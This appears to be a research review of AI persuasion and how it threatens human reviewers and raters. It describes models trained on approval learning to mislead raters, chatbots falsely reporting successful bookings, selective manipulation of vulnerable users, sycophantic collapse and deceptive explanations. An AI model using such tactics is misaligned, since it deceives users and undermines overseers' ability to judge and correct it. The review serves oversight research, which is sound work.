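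A reviewer who verified every sentence an AI wrote could still reach the wrong conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements, as in the list of a software update's benefits that left out a known fault.

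An accuracy instruction also protects people only if the model's operator wants it to be accurate. A safeguard inside the model would be better, and one of the tested models seemed to have one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others, so belief fell by 14 points on average. The researchers had explicitly permitted all the models to invent evidence, and about 41% of Claude's claims in favour of the theories were false, as were more than 80% of Grok's and Gemini's. Training can therefore make a capable model resist instructions to promote such theories, but most developers had not achieved this.

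These participants had no firm view when they started. A person who already rejects a theory, or a gatekeeper who has decided to refuse, might be much harder to persuade.

### Does a warning help?

The obvious protection is to tell people that the system is trying to influence them. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) included such a warning in a study of how AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they already believed. In the standard version, a model argued against that theory without announcing its purpose. In another, the researchers first told participants that the AI would try to change their minds.

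The warning did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or roughly halving the length of the model's replies. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced the effect substantially.

However, if the warning had made people a quarter less persuadable, the experiment would probably have missed it. The researchers chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, and the warned group, at 132 people, was slightly smaller than planned.

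It is also unclear what effect a good warning should have had. The model was arguing against mostly false beliefs and had good evidence, so a sensible listener who was told that it wanted to change her mind should have checked the evidence, found it sound and changed her mind anyway. The result shows that people don't automatically reject an argument once they know its purpose, but not that they would accept a bad one.

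The quiz contests come closer to testing that. All the quiz takers with a partner knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might give unhelpful advice. Claude still misled them more often than the paid humans did. Because there was no unwarned group for comparison, nobody can say whether the warning helped a little, but it clearly didn't keep people from being misled.

Labelling AI-written text has a similar weakness. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a Hebrew-language experiment by Havin and colleagues (2025), in which models were as persuasive as people even when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Readers can't tell from a label whether the text is correct, and a label could even increase their trust if they think machines are more objective than people. A person supervising an AI system already knows that a machine wrote the text, so the label gives them no new information.

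### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People might do better by judging an assistant on its record. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth measured how much participants still relied on it.

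When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people quickly learned to tell the assistants apart. The one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without those answers, people did not learn the difference. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time.

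People trusted the assistant highly from the beginning, rather than gradually as it proved itself. Their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so an assistant that made mistakes nobody could see kept the trust it started with.

This seems to conflict with the quiz contests, in which people grew more sceptical of Claude when it argued for wrong answers. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference, because people who don't know an answer can't easily tell confident bad advice from confident good advice. People working alone answered 70% of the quiz questions correctly, so they often knew enough to recognise bad advice. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and students in a trial run scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

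People who enjoy thinking through problems resisted persuasion best, and flattery was the strategy most strongly correlated with successful persuasion. But showing people the correct answers made the largest difference. For a reviewer, the equivalent is finding out soon afterwards which approvals were mistakes. That is possible for a software update that crashes within an hour, but much harder for a plan whose faults would take years to appear.

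### Small sums and invented products

Ethics rules keep these stakes low, since review boards wouldn't let researchers trick people out of their savings. Small stakes probably make people easier to persuade in one respect, because they have little reason to think hard about a pound. Someone choosing a pension fund, by contrast, can take a week, read about the company and ask a friend.

Invented products also exaggerate the effect. People have no prior knowledge of a fictional supplement and can't look it up, so the model is their only source of information about it. The results may be a poor guide to how well AI could sell people a product they already know and dislike, but they are a better guide to unfamiliar decisions in which the AI supplies nearly all the information.

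On the other hand, the same ethics rules remove much of what a real manipulator would use. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who may be the easiest to exploit. They also found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. The conversations were short and between strangers, whereas a swindler can spend months gaining someone's trust and can frighten them with the prospect of a large loss. We therefore cannot say whether the experiments overstate or understate the danger in general.

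Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, has not been disproved, because nobody has compared AI with trained humans at persuading people to accept a serious loss. But it looks less likely to hold than it did in early 2025, because AI has beaten motivated amateurs at misleading people who ended up worse off, and professionals at raising small donations. The evidence is also consistent with a more cautious version of their view, in which AI changes beliefs easily but has much less influence over actions that require some sacrifice.

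A better test would resemble an AI-box game with real money. Each participant would receive £50, say they intended to keep it, and then face an AI, an experienced salesman or a small team trying to get it for nothing. Half of those who agreed to pay would have to wait a day before the payment became final, to measure how much a delay protects people.

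## Weeks and months of ordinary use

Most people who use a chatbot ask for help with things like emails or recipes, change the subject when they like, and come back the next day. Unlike participants in a short experiment, they never sit through an argument that a researcher has arranged. A system might influence these users more than it influences participants because it has months to do so, or less because users decide what to talk about.

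### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, posted November 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

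Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert effect is small even allowing for chance. If the three groups were equal in size and everyone finished, a simple comparison of two groups would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could be zero, or as large as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow this range, and dropouts would widen it.

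Hiding its intent probably did not make the chatbot less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered British experiment, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, while Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference. But a chatbot that has to stay unnoticed can't openly argue for its position for 15 minutes.

A more likely explanation is that the policy seldom came up. The covert group's average includes people who never mentioned it. If only one person in ten did, and each of them moved by the full 0.36, the group's average would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla measured. The average would be the same if everyone had discussed the policy at length and barely moved, but then we would expect someone who has to discuss the subject to move very little instead of by 0.36.

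General data on chatbot use make rare exposure plausible. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that about 77% of use was for practical guidance, information and writing. Some requests for information concern politics, but few people are likely to ask about the same economic policy week after week.

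The open conversation also had an advantage in timing because it came after the eight weeks. The covert arguments could come at any point during those weeks, so the effects of the early ones had time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one conversation disappears within a month.

Slow, indirect influence can work with repeated exposure. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers asked Americans to follow particular creators during the 2024 election campaign. Some participants did not see their creators' content as political, but their policy preferences still moved to the left. Most participants had guessed that the study was about political attitudes, which could have biased their answers, but viewing histories and donation choices supported the survey results. Creators choose what to post to their followers, whereas a chatbot mostly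 responds to what its user brings up.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Has AI persuasion failed outside the laboratory?

Simon had made a similar argument nearly three months earlier. He considers getting people's attention harder than making a persuasive argument. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs a campaign $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The model can write arguments for almost nothing, but the campaign saves only a quarter to a half of the total because it still has to pay to reach people.

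Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now. He finds none in elections or on social media. He calls persuasion in laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default.

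Much of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had worked, he would have expected Republicans to beat their polls.

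The election result is weak evidence because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and nobody tested this by withholding them from a random set of districts. The advertisements also differed from what the experiments tested. Many were deliberately absurd videos, including one that put a Democratic Senate candidate inside a Trojan horse. The models in the experiments answered people's objections with facts, which a video cannot do.

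Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters came closer to the experiments. A partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three voters in every 1,000. Even if the chatbot won over 21% of those who replied, matching Kalla's open conversation, it would gain fewer than four voters in every 1,000. That could decide only a very close race, and a vote is probably harder to change than a survey answer.

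Foreign influence operations have had the same difficulty. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Failures like these show that AI cannot yet reliably find an audience. They are much weaker evidence about how AI affects someone who is already listening to it. There are also several replies to the broader claim that AI has no influence in the world.

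Outsiders would have trouble seeing a chatbot's influence on its users. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, notes that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their data. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may not have come to light yet. Both points are reasonable explanations for why evidence might be missing, but neither is evidence that the influence occurred.

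It also matters whether anyone was trying to persuade the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton University research centre, describes an audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Participants asked about candidates and voting with the system's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

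These preliminary results suggest that ordinary use contains little deliberate political persuasion, so the lack of an effect on election results is weak evidence about how much a system could sway voters through deliberate persuasion. A slant towards each user's own side would also mostly cancel out in the national vote, since Democrats and Republicans could each become a little more certain without changing the totals.

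Researchers covertly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that these comments changed minds more often than people's comments did. The experiment ended early, and Jaidka and Ahmed later studied the tactics of its AI agents in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026). The result contradicts Tadepalli's claim that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory, but it fits his explanation, because the forum's members ask for arguments.

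The limits on attention may also weaken. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence a decision-maker directly and through close allies and social media, and that people might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. This prediction concerns systems with far more reach than a campaign's chatbot, so evidence from the midterms cannot refute it.

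### Attachment and reliance

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, depend on the user already wanting to talk to them, so they do not need to compete for attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells across six popular apps and found that the apps answered roughly 40% of them with emotional tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

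In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, kept people in the conversation. The replies also made participants more inclined to stop using the app.

This is a small test of the claim about resolve, because someone who types "goodbye" has already decided to go. Giving in took only a little time, though, and some people may have stayed just long enough to be polite or to object. The study shows that text can delay a person who has decided to leave a conversation, but not that it can get a determined person to do something dangerous.

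Romance scams involve much larger losses. The scammer builds intimacy by text, often for weeks, then asks the victim to invest money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues ran a small week-long experiment in which participants chatted with human operators and with a language model without knowing which was which. The participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

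In this study, the AI had more than 14 minutes, and people still did more of what it asked. But the researchers could ethically make only a harmless request, so the study doesn't show whether the same participants would have given away their savings. The comparison was also too small to estimate the difference precisely.

Neither study shows how often ordinary assistants affect people's judgement. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used automated tools to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant could weaken a person's ability to judge a situation or make decisions. Glavcom's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The New York Times, puts serious cases at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type of risk. In some cases Claude endorsed one-sided accusations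 against a user's partner, and in others it drafted confrontational messages that users sent and later regretted.

At those rates, the sample would contain between 150 and 1,500 serious cases of each type. A hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 to 100,000 of each a day. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so complaints are a poor way to find such cases.

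The study had no control group, and a person furious with his partner might have sent an equally harsh message after talking to a friend. The researchers mostly saw the conversations, not what happened afterwards. This was also a company's study of its own product. Still, it covers real decisions in people's lives, which the experiments could not.

In many of these cases the system agreed with users and helped them go further in a direction they had already chosen, without any aim of its own. The disempowerment study is therefore better evidence about reliance on AI than about AI overcoming a user's resistance. Glavcom reports that in another Anthropic sample, Claude agreed excessively in 9% of conversations seeking personal advice and in 25% of those about relationships.

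People rarely challenge ChatGPT's answers. *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, from the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed, describes a Rutgers University study of about 40 million messages from some 74,000 Americans. Users disputed the answer in 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for supporting evidence in 0.22%. Many of the undisputed answers may have been correct, and some users may have checked them elsewhere, but someone who accepts an answer without asking for evidence will also accept a wrong one.

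Long use may reduce contact with the people who could notice a mistake. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group met more people in person and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 on the study's standardised scale. Two weeks after that group resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16. Some participants said they had asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

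The loneliness result is fragile. According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, the researchers sized the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3, and a fifth of the participants dropped out, more of them from the control group. Participants also reported their own loneliness. Whom they consulted matters more for persuasion. Most used AI mainly for productivity, yet it seems to have replaced some of their conversations with other people.

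#### Users who defended a system

Attachment can also affect decisions about the system itself. In the best-known early case, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing LaMDA, the company's conversational model, for discriminatory language. In 2022 he became convinced it was sentient, said so publicly and tried to find it a lawyer. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them, and it later dismissed him.

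Lemoine was a kind of overseer, and he came to side with the system he was checking. This one case cannot show how common that is, or how much LaMDA's words influenced him compared with beliefs he already held. His colleagues had access to the same system and disagreed with him, which is some evidence for having more than one reviewer.

A larger group of users defended GPT-4o, the OpenAI model whose April 2025 update was notoriously sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 that August, users protested, many describing the loss in personal terms, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite more protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

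The campaign shows that attached users can make a developer reverse a decision to withdraw a system, which is an obstacle for anyone who needs to switch one off. But there is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to win defenders. Customers campaign to keep many kinds of discontinued products, and some of these users had practical reasons, such as preferring the model's writing. The campaign failed in the end, although OpenAI might have found it harder to refuse a larger group.

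### When the listener cannot change the subject

Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for its user to raise the right subject. A system that needs approval for a proposal doesn't have to wait, because the reviewer is there to discuss that proposal. If the covert chatbot did poorly mainly because the policy seldom came up, its result should give a reviewer little reassurance. The open conversation, which moved attitudes more than ten times as far, is closer to the reviewer's situation.

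The difference could be large in practice. Suppose a reviewer would approve 40 of 100 borderline proposals on the evidence alone. She would approve 41 if the system's arguments raised her approval rate by 1 percentage point, and 61 if they raised it by 21 points. Neither figure is a forecast, because opinions on economic policy are a poor stand-in for expert decisions.

Shopping experiments show that covert persuasion can succeed when it concerns the user's own task. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,012 participants chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational AI system. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling participants. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book.

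The participants had come for a book, so every message gave the system an opportunity to steer their choice. They also had little reason to resist, since getting a slightly worse e-book hardly matters and most people don't know a large catalogue well. A reviewer has more at stake, but she also asks the system about the option it is promoting, and she may know just as little about the alternatives it leaves out.

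People may be influenced by an AI's political bias even when they notice it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes a study in which people discussed political questions, including how to divide a budget, with politically biased models. When asked afterwards, about half of those with a biased model said they had recognised the bias, and they had been influenced as much as those who hadn't. Some may have recognised it only after making their decisions, however. The models influenced people mainly through framing, rather than through obvious devices such as appeals to authority. Participants who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less influenced.

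A system can also influence people who are required to use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a study in which participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some of them on assigned personal topics. It reports that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Emotional support is very different from approving a technical proposal, but a reviewer's contact with a system is also daily and assigned.

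A reviewer's best protection may be other people, but regular use of AI could make her less likely to consult them. iProfesional describes a study by Chow, Saha, Das Swain and colleagues in which 248 office workers read descriptions of workplace situations. When the situation involved AI, they said they would be less likely to ask colleagues for help, especially with brainstorming. These were intentions in imaginary situations, and people may behave differently at work. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who is free to consult colleagues may gradually stop doing so, even if the system never discourages her.

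Unlike a single conversation, long contact also lets a reviewer compare what the system told her last month with what happened. In the quiz contests described earlier, people became more sceptical of Claude within ten questions. An organisation can help by recording the system's claims and checking them later. It could also let the reviewer examine the evidence and write down a provisional decision before she reads the system's case, which would give her some of the freedom that protected Kalla's participants.

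## Raters misled by the systems they grade

Reviewers' judgements can also shape the systems they review, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters approve convincing mistakes, training makes such mistakes more common and the system harder for the next person to check.

### How training on approval works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a separate "reward model" to predict those choices, because people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training requires. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

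chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model writes many answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that developers want correct answers, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards only predicted approval. In a hypothetical example, a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones, so its overall approval rate is 67.5% (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 45). Raising its accuracy to 60% would lift approval to 72%. Keeping its accuracy at 50% but making its wrong answers convincing enough to win approval 65% of the time would lift overall approval to 77.5%.

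The problem also reinforces itself. At the start, raters approve 90% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, so each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by 0.45 points. Once they approve 65% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 0.25 points, so training rewards accuracy less.

A model can mislead its raters without intending to. The training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score, whether that was a correct answer or a confident tone. The resulting text can still be manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

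### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of a small language model before and after this kind of training. For the reading task, they hired 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For each question, the model chose one of two options and argued for it. The passages averaged nearly 4,000 words, and the raters had three minutes. They would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a passage in that time, so they had to rely partly on the model's argument.

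In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One imitated earlier ratings of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few such tests.

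| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely improved. It had mostly become more convincing, and raters mistook this for improvement. To keep the comparison fair, the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Carelessness does not explain the change, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

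Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which gave readers an easy reason to doubt it. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more believable, and its wrong programs were harder to read.

In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead of predicted approval. Its accuracy rose, and it misled raters far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

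#### The later criticism

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious faults in the reading task. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The language model was given only a short extract, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Training could therefore improve only how convincing the argument sounded.

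When Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version largely as published, the score again rose without any gain in accuracy. When they switched to a newer model and gave both models the full passages, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the original cuts restored, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose, so the original result seems to have also depended on other details of the set-up.

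Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the part with human raters. In the programming task, about 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short, which is a smaller fault, and nobody has shown how much it affected the result. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute whether this study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

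By their account, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper had not mentioned it. This defence has some merit, because people who grade difficult work often can't consult everything it is based on, and a reviewer of a very capable system may always be in that position. But it doesn't explain why the language model itself couldn't see the passage, since a capable system would usually have the information it needs to be right.

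The study therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads raters. It does show that human raters, paid to be accurate, became worse at judging a model after it had learned to score well on a reward that did not depend on the truth.

### Users who are easy to please

Paid raters usually follow instructions and judge answers to strangers' questions. Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which costs nothing and reflects what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could go wrong with this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Micah Carroll also criticized the Wen study, so his objection there was to the experiment, not the general worry.

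Another language model played the users. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions or to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice the user was considering.

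The researchers first assumed that every user would reward such behaviour. They then made most of the simulated users in a therapy setting independent-minded, and only 2% gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful habits in the 2% and gave the others sensible advice. It picked up on differences in the users' backgrounds even when the descriptions did not directly call anyone gullible.

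Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no vulnerable users. Even if the sample includes two, their bad conversations hardly change the average. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to remove problematic conversations worked better, but not everywhere. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began to discourage people from booking at all.

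No real people took part in the study, which is its main weakness. The researchers wrote the users' personalities and decided which answers those users would reward. They also acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. Real users may give fainter signs of being easy to influence. The study shows that training can produce selective manipulation if some users reward it, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

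Williams and colleagues also explain that paid raters are safer in one respect, because a model normally has no information about the individual who will grade its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. A reviewer who uses the same system every day is less anonymous, so if her approvals became training data, the system could learn what persuades her in particular.

### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

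A real case occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

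Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who liked it. Results from OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the test results and user feedback were favourable.

The trial with users was unlikely to expose this fault because it measured user approval, which is much the same thing the new reward had trained the model to earn. The experts were useful because they judged the answers against a different standard. Any organisation that trains a system on its reviewers' approvals would have the same problem if it then used the approval rate to show that the system was working.

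OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is an early assessment by the company itself, which had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. But unlike the experiments, the case was not artificial. Real approval data went into a widely used product, and the people responsible for checking the result approved it.

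### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have since tried to train sycophancy out of their models. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's technical report on the model, describes a training reward meant to reduce it.

The problem persists in newer models, at least when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. The model under test "collapsed" if it stated the user's false belief as a general truth. Some of the 200 opening questions contained a factual error, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the rest assumed a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in collapse.

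| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

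Models often gave in while their written reasoning still contained the right answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro held its position on traffic lights for 11 turns and gave in on the twelfth, even though it described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning. Written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, but ignorance alone doesn't seem to explain these failures.

Users in the Rutgers data rarely disputed ChatGPT's answers, so few real users would argue for 25 turns. The five-turn figures are more relevant to everyday use, and they are still high for false facts. A reviewer who pushes back a few times to test an answer could easily mistake the model's eventual agreement for confirmation that she was right.

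#### Do raters really prefer flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found only partial support for the simple explanation that models learn to agree with people because people reward agreement. In three collections of human ratings, the share of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie.

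Agreeing with users is often correct, so cases where the user is wrong better show whether flattery sways raters. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who the raters are and what they think their job is may therefore matter as much as any general human weakness for flattery.

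Information about the user can also make a system more sycophantic. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. A work assistant that remembers a reviewer's opinions might therefore be less useful for checking them, even if the memory makes it more convenient.

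Sycophancy may distort ratings more than it changes minds. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 616 participants in which people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The model moved opinions toward the side it was told to take. Sycophancy was associated with how people experienced the conversation, but not with larger changes in opinion. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, linked flattery to successful persuasion.

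Neither study varied flattery on its own, and nearly all of Frantzi and colleagues' conversations contained some, so there were few without it for comparison. But if the findings are right, a developer can infer from a rater's satisfaction that the conversation was pleasant, and very little about whether it was accurate or changed the rater's mind.

### Explanations as an aid to judgement

Asking a system to explain its answers helps raters catch wrong ones as long as wrong answers tend to come with bad explanations. Before training, Wen and colleagues' model sometimes contradicted itself when defending a wrong option, which could alert a rater to the error. Training on approval made these contradictions less common.

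Danry and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025). Participants judged whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI system that was sometimes deceptive. A false verdict with an explanation misled people more than a false verdict alone, and deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones.

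The deceptive explanations may have done better because a deceptive explanation can include whatever would be most convincing, while an honest one is limited to the facts, which may be dull or incomplete. Headlines that surprise people could also have contributed.

Participants found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. Checking the logic is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot show whether the stated facts are true.

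A correct answer can also come with a poor explanation. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for answering the reading questions correctly, not for the quality of its arguments. Raters generally found the arguments unconvincing and often chose "not sure". A reviewer who judged systems by their explanations would undervalue such a system and might prefer a less accurate one that wrote better.

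### Two systems arguing before a judge

A rater might do better if a second system had a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. They expected honesty to win because an opponent can defeat a false story by refuting any one part of it.

Suppose an AI system claims that 1,024 payments add up to £50,000 when the true total is lower, and the judge has no time to add them up. A second system, arguing against the first, asks it for the subtotal of each half. Either the subtotals visibly fail to add up to £50,000, or at least one of them is false. The second system picks a false subtotal and asks for the subtotals of its two halves. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single payment, which the judge can check against the receipt.

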